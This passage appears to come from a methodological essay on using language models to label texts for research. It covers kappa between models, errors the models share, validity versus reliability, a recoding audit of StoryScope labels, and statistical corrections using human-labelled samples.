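| 226 others | Above 0.8 for most pairs | Third-party labels in PubChem | 65–77% |
| The same set, where available | As above | BARD | 79–87% |

For the second group, the same model labels look poor or fairly good depending on which database they are compared with. Van Weesep and colleagues trust BARD most, because scientists involved in the original experiments reviewed its labels. Some of the errors the models seemed to share were therefore probably mistakes in the third-party labels, but the kappa between models would be the same whichever database was right.

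A surface cue can lead several models to the same mistake. The title of one bioassay began "A cell-based HTS", but the test used a malaria parasite, a single-celled organism. The definitions in the prompt place such organisms under "organism-based" and reserve "cell-based" for cells from multicellular organisms. Four of the seven models still chose "cell-based", and some of them quoted the correct fact about the parasite to support their answer. The human expert also relied heavily on titles at first, and changed several labels after discussing the official definition.

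Van Weesep and colleagues also tested how much the models used the definitions by removing them from the prompt for 500 bioassays, leaving only the names of the formats. This changed between 3% and 11% of each model's labels. Reversing the order of the formats changed less than 3%, so the definitions had some effect. But most labels stayed the same without them, presumably because the names are established terms. The high kappa is therefore mainly evidence that the models share an understanding of "cell-based" and "biochemical", and only weak evidence that the official definitions are clear.

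### Three models that disagreed

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three small models judged whether a chatbot's answer to a mental health question advised the patient to manage symptoms at home, to seek medical care, or to get tests or see a specialist. The models' mean kappa was only 0.118.

One of the three models, a version of Llama 3, labelled almost every answer "yes" in the first two categories, and its kappa with the other two, OLMo and Qwen, was close to zero throughout. OLMo and Qwen reached a kappa of 0.48 with each other on managing symptoms at home and 0.375 on tests and specialists. The low average therefore mostly reflects one rater that hardly distinguished between answers. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so we don't know how accurate OLMo and Qwen were.

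A low kappa between models shows that a study's result may depend on which model assigned the labels. According to OLMo's labels, answers recommended medical care more often when the patient's message was written in a style that lacked detail than in one attentive to detail. Qwen's labels for the same answers showed the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher using only one of these models could have confidently published either conclusion.

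People may find a definition clear even when language models disagree about how to apply it. In the study of rituals, for example, people agreed closely about singing although the models did not. Before rewriting a definition, the researcher should compare how often each model marks the feature as present, check that the sample contains enough positives, and replace any model that is too weak for the task. If two capable models mark the feature as present about equally often and still disagree, the wording is a more likely cause, and the researcher should read the disputed items.

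### Scoring many features in one call

To save money, researchers often ask a model to answer many questions about a text in a single call, so its earlier answers can influence later ones. Misreading the text can also affect several answers at once. For example, if the model attributes a quoted speaker's doubts to the author, it may wrongly say that the author expresses uncertainty, sounds apologetic and avoids taking a position. Calling the model separately for each question would remove the influence of earlier answers, but the model could still misread the quotation each time.

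Kappa for individual features can easily miss this problem. Suppose two unrelated features each occur in 20% of texts. A model misreads a random 10% of texts and marks both features as present in them. It labels all other texts correctly. The model then marks each feature as present in 28% of texts, and both in 13.6%. The correlation between the two sets of labels is 0.29, although the features are unrelated.

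Suppose a second model makes the same kind of mistake, but on a different random 10% of texts. Kappa between the models is 0.64 for each feature, so both definitions pass a cut-off of 0.6. Both models' labels also show the same false correlation of 0.29, which makes it look like a replicated finding. If the two models made the mistake on the same texts, kappa would be 1.

The earlier rule for how unreliable labels weaken a correlation doesn't apply to related errors like these, and adding more texts only makes the estimate of the false correlation more precise.

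A researcher can detect the problem by scoring a random subset of texts with one feature per call and comparing both the labels and the correlations between features. Randomizing the question order for each text also helps, because no question then always follows the same one. If both models receive the same fixed order, any effect it has can become another shared error and raise kappa. After this check, the reliability test should use the same number of questions per call as the full study, for the reasons that *StoryScope* and *SlopShape* illustrated.

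### How to check agreement between models

Choosing models from different families is the easiest precaution, but it gives limited protection. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer or an architecture increased agreement on wrong answers by only a few percentage points, from an already high level. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers as between three Gemini models.

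Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker one reduces shared errors more. On RewardBench, the average error correlation for such pairs was 0.07, but the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A low kappa would then often reflect the weaker model's lack of ability, so the screen would reject clear definitions.

Human labels on a subsample are a better check, especially if people label items on which the models agree, because comparing the models' answers can't reveal errors they share. In the earlier example with partly shared errors, the models agreed on 140 yeses and 740 noes. A person who labelled 50 of the shared yeses and 100 of the shared noes would find about 16 mistakes among the yeses and about eight missed cases among the noes. As in any comparison with a human baseline, two people should label these items without seeing the models' answers.

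When models are accurate, small subsamples give only a rough estimate of their shared errors. A model that is right 92% of the time makes about eight mistakes in 100 random items, too few to measure how often another model makes the same ones. Even with 400 items, the 95% interval for the error correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 ran from 0.42 to 0.68. When screening hundreds of definitions, people could check a few shared labels for each and label more items only where they find several mistakes.

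Items with known answers allow the researcher to measure accuracy without labelling a large sample. For the uncertainty definition, the researcher could take confident responses and add a sentence such as "I could easily be wrong about this" to half of them. If two models both miss the added sentence, the researcher knows they share an error. But artificial examples are often easier than real ones, so high accuracy on them doesn't guarantee the same in the full collection. If a language model writes the examples, a person should confirm that each one has the intended answer, because the writer and the raters may share a misunderstanding.

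The most useful known-answer items separate the definition from words that usually accompany the feature. For uncertainty, a researcher could write equal numbers of four kinds of response:

| | Contains "may" or "might" | Does not contain either word |
|---|---|---|
| **Expresses uncertainty about its answer** | "It may have been 1912, but I'm not sure." | "I could easily be wrong about this date." |
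| **Does not express uncertainty about its answer** | "This medicine may cause drowsiness." | "The treaty dates from 1912." |

Two models that only look for "may" and "might" would have a kappa of 1 but be right on only half of the items, those in the top left and bottom right cells. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for the other two cells, where the word and the definition give different answers. For the bioassays, the equivalent items would be tests on yeast or bacteria with "cell-based" in the title.

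As a final check, a researcher can repeat the experiment by van Weesep and colleagues and remove the definition. If the models assign almost the same labels when given only the words "expresses uncertainty", their agreement comes mostly from what they learned about those words in training. The researcher can also restore the definition and replace the feature's name with a neutral one, such as "feature 12", so that the models rely on the definition's wording. If kappa then falls sharply, the definition depended on the name, and the researcher should write out whatever the name supplied.

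## Does a definition that passes measure what it is meant to measure?

If two raters still agree after the researcher hides a feature's name, they are probably relying on the wording of its definition. But that wording may describe something other than what the researcher wants to study. The earlier keyword definition, which matches any response that contains *may*, *might* or *perhaps*, has this problem whatever the feature is called.

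### How kappa limits validity

The formula for shared errors in the previous section shows how reliability and validity are related. If we subtract the part of kappa that comes from shared mistakes, C / [q(1−q)], the rest equals the squared correlation between either rater's labels and the truth, so

correlation with the truth = √(kappa − C / [q(1−q)])

Unless the raters tend to make mistakes on different items, C is zero or positive, so the correlation can't exceed the square root of kappa. A low kappa therefore rules out accurate labels. For example, if kappa is 0.36, the correlation is at most 0.6. Even when kappa is 1, the correlation can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how many mistakes the raters share.

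For validity, "the truth" means whether an item has the property the researcher cares about. Any mismatch between that property and the definition is then an error shared by every rater who follows the wording. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses express uncertainty, and 120 of those 200 contain one of the three words, as do 160 of the other 800. Raters who apply the keyword definition perfectly have a kappa of 1, but their labels have a correlation of only 0.36 with uncertainty. If raters who use the original wording have a kappa of 0.6 and make independent errors, their labels have a correlation of 0.77 with uncertainty. A kappa cut-off of 0.7 would keep the keyword definition and drop the original wording, even though the original wording measures uncertainty better.

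### Why screens favour surface features

The keyword definition has the higher kappa because raters can look for a word without interpreting the response. Any definition that refers to wording or format has the same advantage. The human graders of economics answers, for example, agreed far better on a formal check than on a judgement about argumentation. With a cut-off of 0.6, only the formal check would pass, although the quality of the argument is often the reason for setting an essay question. Kappa also puts rare features at a disadvantage, so a study of dangerous responses could reject the definitions it needs most.

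*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The paper's system, ExperiGen, uses language models to propose hypotheses about a collection of texts, label the relevant features and run statistical tests. To check the labelling, three experts judged 1,000 items, half from Twitter and half from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. Each set had five yes-or-no features, ranging from exclamation marks and topic to metaphor and politically charged language.

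The experts' kappa was 0.69. Against their majority labels, GPT-5-chat had an average F1 of 0.80, and the smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had 0.71. The best classifier based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, had 0.56. The embedding-based classifiers matched the language models on topic and exclamations but did much worse on sentiment, political charge and metaphor.

This suggests that weak raters fail first on features that require interpretation, so screening with a weak rater would tend to drop those features. It is much weaker evidence about people or capable language models. The kappa of 0.69 and the F1 scores combine all ten features, so they don't show whether either group, the experts or the language models, had more trouble with metaphor than with exclamation marks.

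Researchers can also narrow a concept to its surface signs before any screening. One ExperiGen hypothesis was that "accuracy-motivating elements" make counterarguments more persuasive. GPT-4o looked for phrases such as "studies show" and "try asking yourself". Raters could easily agree on whether a comment contains these phrases, but a comment can present evidence without using any of them. Experts who reviewed ExperiGen's hypotheses suggested that keyword-based detection should take the full comment into account.

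A researcher can check whether a screen has narrowed a concept by listing the aspects the definitions should cover and seeing which ones remain after screening. If an important aspect is missing, better examples or more raters per item may make its definition usable.

### Evidence of validity

A direct test of validity compares the judgements of experts who haven't seen the definition with the labels that other raters assigned using it. For uncertainty, the experts might read 200 responses and judge whether each one would give a reader the impression that the answer could be wrong. The keyword definition would do badly on this test despite its perfect kappa.

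The researcher can also change something that should affect the feature. If a model is told to admit doubt, more of its responses should get a yes for uncertainty. If telling it to be polite has the same effect, the definition is probably measuring politeness as well.

Predicting an outcome is weaker evidence. ExperiGen and an earlier system both found that speeches in the US Congress containing "I ask unanimous consent" were more likely to come from Republicans. A computer can detect this phrase without error, so reliability was not a problem. But the phrase is a procedural request rather than partisan language, and the majority party used it about 3.2 times as often as the minority. About 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When ExperiGen accounted for majority status, the link with party almost disappeared, and in a Congress with a Democratic majority it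 reversed.

The same caution applies to *StoryScope*. Russell and colleagues distinguished human-written from model-written stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 (macro-F1, which averages performance on the two groups) using only features they classed as narrative. The labels therefore contain information about whether a human or a model wrote a story, but those for "explicitness of causality" could do so even if they mostly reflected prose style. The score was 93.9 on stories edited to change their style, which makes style an unlikely explanation for the result as a whole but doesn't show that each feature measures what its name suggests.

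### Four hundred stories read again

For *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Mehdy Sedaghat Payam recoded 400 of the model-written stories in *StoryScope*. He chose 14 features, two from each of seven aspects of narrative, before looking at their values. While coding, he read the full stories but did not see the prompts, the models' names or the labels from Gemini 3 Flash. He started from labels prepared with AI assistance and reviewed them himself.

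Payam compared his labels with the originals for 200 of the stories. On average, they matched exactly 49% of the time, with large differences between features:

| Feature | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Grammatical person of the narration | 85.5% |
| Whether there is a single clear climax | 79.5% |
| Overall shape of the plot | 77.0% |
| Chronological structure | 60.5% |
| Explicitness of causal links | 29.0% |
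| Whether the protagonist initiates or reacts | 28.5% |
| How strongly the story withholds information | 27.6% |
| Types of relationship present | 2.5% |

Part of this pattern fits the idea that surface features are easier to agree on, since pronouns are easier to identify than a protagonist's initiative. But agreement was high on the shape of a plot, which also requires interpretation. Agreement also varied with the kind of answer, from 69.2% on the two yes-or-no features to 37.0% on the three with ordered answers. For relationship types, raters could choose several answers, and only identical sets counted as a match. The average overlap between the sets was 0.40.

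The high kappa that Russell and colleagues reported between people and the model doesn't contradict the audit. They pooled judgements on many features from only 12 stories, so agreement on some of those features could still have been low.

Payam then tested whether the recoding affected a conclusion about how similar the models' stories are. He calculated a convergence index from the average difference between two models' stories when they had the same prompt (D_same) and when they had different but similar prompts (D_matched):

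index = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

An index of 0.4 means that stories from the same prompt differ 40% less than stories from similar prompts. Using the same 400 stories and 14 features, he obtained these results:

| | Original labels | Recoded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, same prompt | 0.138 | 0.320 |
| Average difference, similar prompts | 0.253 | 0.404 |
| Mean index over 40 prompts | 0.380 | 0.187 |

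Payam calculated the index for each prompt before averaging, so it can't be calculated exactly from the two rows above it. The recoding roughly halved the index, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 0.081 to 0.293. The recoded data still show that models write more similar stories from the same prompt, but the estimated size of this effect depends heavily on who labelled the stories.

The results for individual aspects are less certain. The index was clearly positive for all seven aspects with the original labels for all 51,240 stories in Payam's main analysis. With the recoded labels, the intervals for five aspects included zero, although two features and 40 prompts are too few to estimate any one aspect precisely.

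The audit can't show whether Payam's labels or Gemini 3 Flash's are better. The index could be lower with Payam's labels because he made random mistakes, which would make the stories look more different from one another, or because Gemini 3 Flash missed real differences between stories that share a premise. Payam often gave a definite answer, such as "mostly initiates key actions", where Gemini 3 Flash gave a mixed one, and either could be right.

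A second annotator would have helped to separate these explanations. If two independent annotators had agreed with each other but not with Gemini 3 Flash, the original labels would be the likely problem. If they had also disagreed with each other, the definitions would be a more likely cause. But Payam was the only annotator, the AI-assisted labels may have influenced him, and he did not keep the original coding sheets. The audit also included no human-written stories, so it did not retest how well the features distinguish them from model-written ones.

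### How label errors change a comparison

Whether such errors matter depends on how the researcher uses the labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether responses that express uncertainty are correct less often. Suppose also that the true rates are 50% correct for those responses and 80% for the others, a difference of 30 percentage points.

The effect of labelling errors depends on two shares. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of yes labels that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of no labels that are correct. If PPV is 0.6, the responses marked yes are a mixture of 60% uncertain and 40% other responses, so 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62% of them contain a correct answer. If NPV is 0.9, the figure for responses marked no is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. The measured difference is 15 points, half the true one. In general, if labelling errors are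 unrelated to the outcome,

measured difference = true difference × (PPV + NPV − 1)

This factor is especially small for rare features. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it is 0.80 when half of the items have the feature and 0.32 when 5% do.

A different factor applies when the feature is the outcome, as when a researcher compares how often two models express uncertainty. If the error rates are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In this example, that factor is 0.8 at any prevalence.

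Rater errors can distort a comparison more when their rates differ between the models. Suppose model A expresses uncertainty in 30% of its responses and model B in 20%, but B often opens with a polite "I think". The rater finds 90% of the true cases for both models but wrongly marks 5% of A's other responses and 20% of B's. The measured rates are 30.5% for A and 34% for B, so B appears to express uncertainty more often than A.

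A second rater with the same habit would agree with the first, so kappa could be close to 1. It could be just as high if both raters missed B's real expressions of doubt, an error that would exaggerate A's lead instead. Kappa therefore can't show the direction of the bias, but comparing the labels with expert judgements separately for each model can.

In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta trained classifiers on labels from simulated human coders who made different kinds of errors. A classifier could still learn from unreliable labels if the disagreements looked like random noise, but it also learned any consistent mistakes. If the test data contained the same mistakes, the classifier appeared more accurate than it was, and this could happen even when the labels had a reliability of 0.8.

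Random errors are a problem too, because they hide real effects. Sengupta and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels that ExperiGen used. On a dataset of news headlines, the number of statistically significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 15 with 10% of labels flipped and to 12 with 20%. On hotel reviews, it fell from 16 to 13 and then to 10 at the same rates.

### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

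Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to the wrong statistical conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from social science studies and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human reference labels supported.

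The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues.

Agreement between human annotators did not correlate with the risk that a model's labels would lead to the wrong conclusion. A high kappa between people is therefore not evidence that a model's labels will lead to the right one, even if it shows that people understand the definition. More accurate models carried less risk, so comparing a model's labels with human ones is still useful, but accuracy explained much less of the variation in risk than the type of task did.

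The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk because no style of prompt was consistently safer. But different combinations of model and prompt failed on different hypotheses, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could choose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts to get it. Such a researcher could find a significant effect for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results and report every combination tried.

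The error rates partly reflect how strict the comparison was. They approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05, where relabeling a few items can change whether a result is significant. Some of these conclusions might also have changed if other people had supplied the reference labels.

### Correcting estimates with a human-labelled sample

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) found in a simulation that labels with 90% accuracy could still bias a regression badly. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The researchers proposed design-based supervised learning, which uses expert labels for a random sample to correct the estimate for the whole collection.

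Suppose a language model labels 3,000 of 10,000 responses as expressing uncertainty. A researcher draws 500 of the 10,000 at random for an expert to label. The expert rejects 60 of the model's positive labels and finds 10 cases the model missed, so the model's count for the sample is 50 too high. Each sampled response represents 20, so the researcher subtracts 50 × 20 = 1,000 from 3,000 and estimates that 2,000 responses, or 20%, express uncertainty.

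For a regression, the method applies the same correction to each item. The researcher first trains a statistical model on the expert-labelled items to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other information. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for each item comes from a version trained without that item's part of the data. Items outside the sample keep their predicted value. For items in the sample,

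corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection

The corrected values then replace the labels in the regression. Individual values can look absurd. For example, if the prediction is 1, the expert's label is 0 and the item had a 0.05 probability of being selected for expert labeling, the corrected value is −19. The correction is this large because it also accounts for similar errors among items that the expert did not label, so the values are useful only in aggregate.

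The method works even if the language model's labels are heavily biased, but it has other requirements:

- The researcher must know each item's probability of selection, and no item may have a probability of zero. Sampling more of the model's yeses is fine, but picking items that look interesting is not.
- The whole collection must be available when the researcher draws the sample, so the correction doesn't automatically carry over to texts from a new source.
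- The expert labels must be accurate, because the method treats them as the truth.
- In this version, the labelled feature must be the outcome of the regression. A researcher who wants to use it to predict something else needs a different version.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a similar method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It computes an estimate from the model's labels, then subtracts the error measured on items that also have trusted labels. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in that correction. The basic form of the method requires the items with trusted labels to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. For estimating how common a feature is, the calculation is essentially the one in the example of 10,000 responses.

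The precision that the language model adds depends on its accuracy. In that example, the 9,500 extra model labels add little, because the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the 500 expert labels alone. If the model had made only 10 mistakes in each direction in the sample, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, the same as with about 2,000 expert labels alone.

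This helps explain a trade-off that Baumann and colleagues found. Correction methods of this kind reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were combined without correction. Even with 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, because a small sample often misses real effects.

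### Should a researcher correct an estimate or drop the feature?

A kappa screen takes fewer human labels than correction when there are hundreds of definitions. Labelling 500 stories for each of the 304 features in *StoryScope* would take 152,000 human labels. When a study explores many features to find a few promising ones, it makes sense to screen the definitions first and then correct the estimates for the features that matter to its conclusions.

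For those features, correction lets the researcher keep a definition even if models apply it badly. In the study of rituals, people agreed closely on synchronous singing, but the models did not. A screen using two models would probably have removed the feature. With a random sample of human labels, the researcher could keep it and estimate how common synchronous singing is without bias from the models' errors.

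Correction doesn't help if the experts disagree with each other. Suppose one expert finds uncertainty in 20% of responses and another in 30%. Their labels would give different corrected estimates, perhaps each with a narrow confidence interval. The researcher should therefore measure agreement between experts before paying for a large sample, and revise the definition if agreement is low.

The experts' instructions also determine what the corrected estimate measures. If they label responses for the words "may", "might" or "perhaps", the correction gives an accurate estimate of how often those words appear. If they judge whether each response expresses uncertainty, the researcher can estimate how common uncertainty is, even when the language model has only searched for the three words. The keyword labels are then an inexpensive predictor of the experts' judgements, and the correction accounts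 for the cases where the two disagree.
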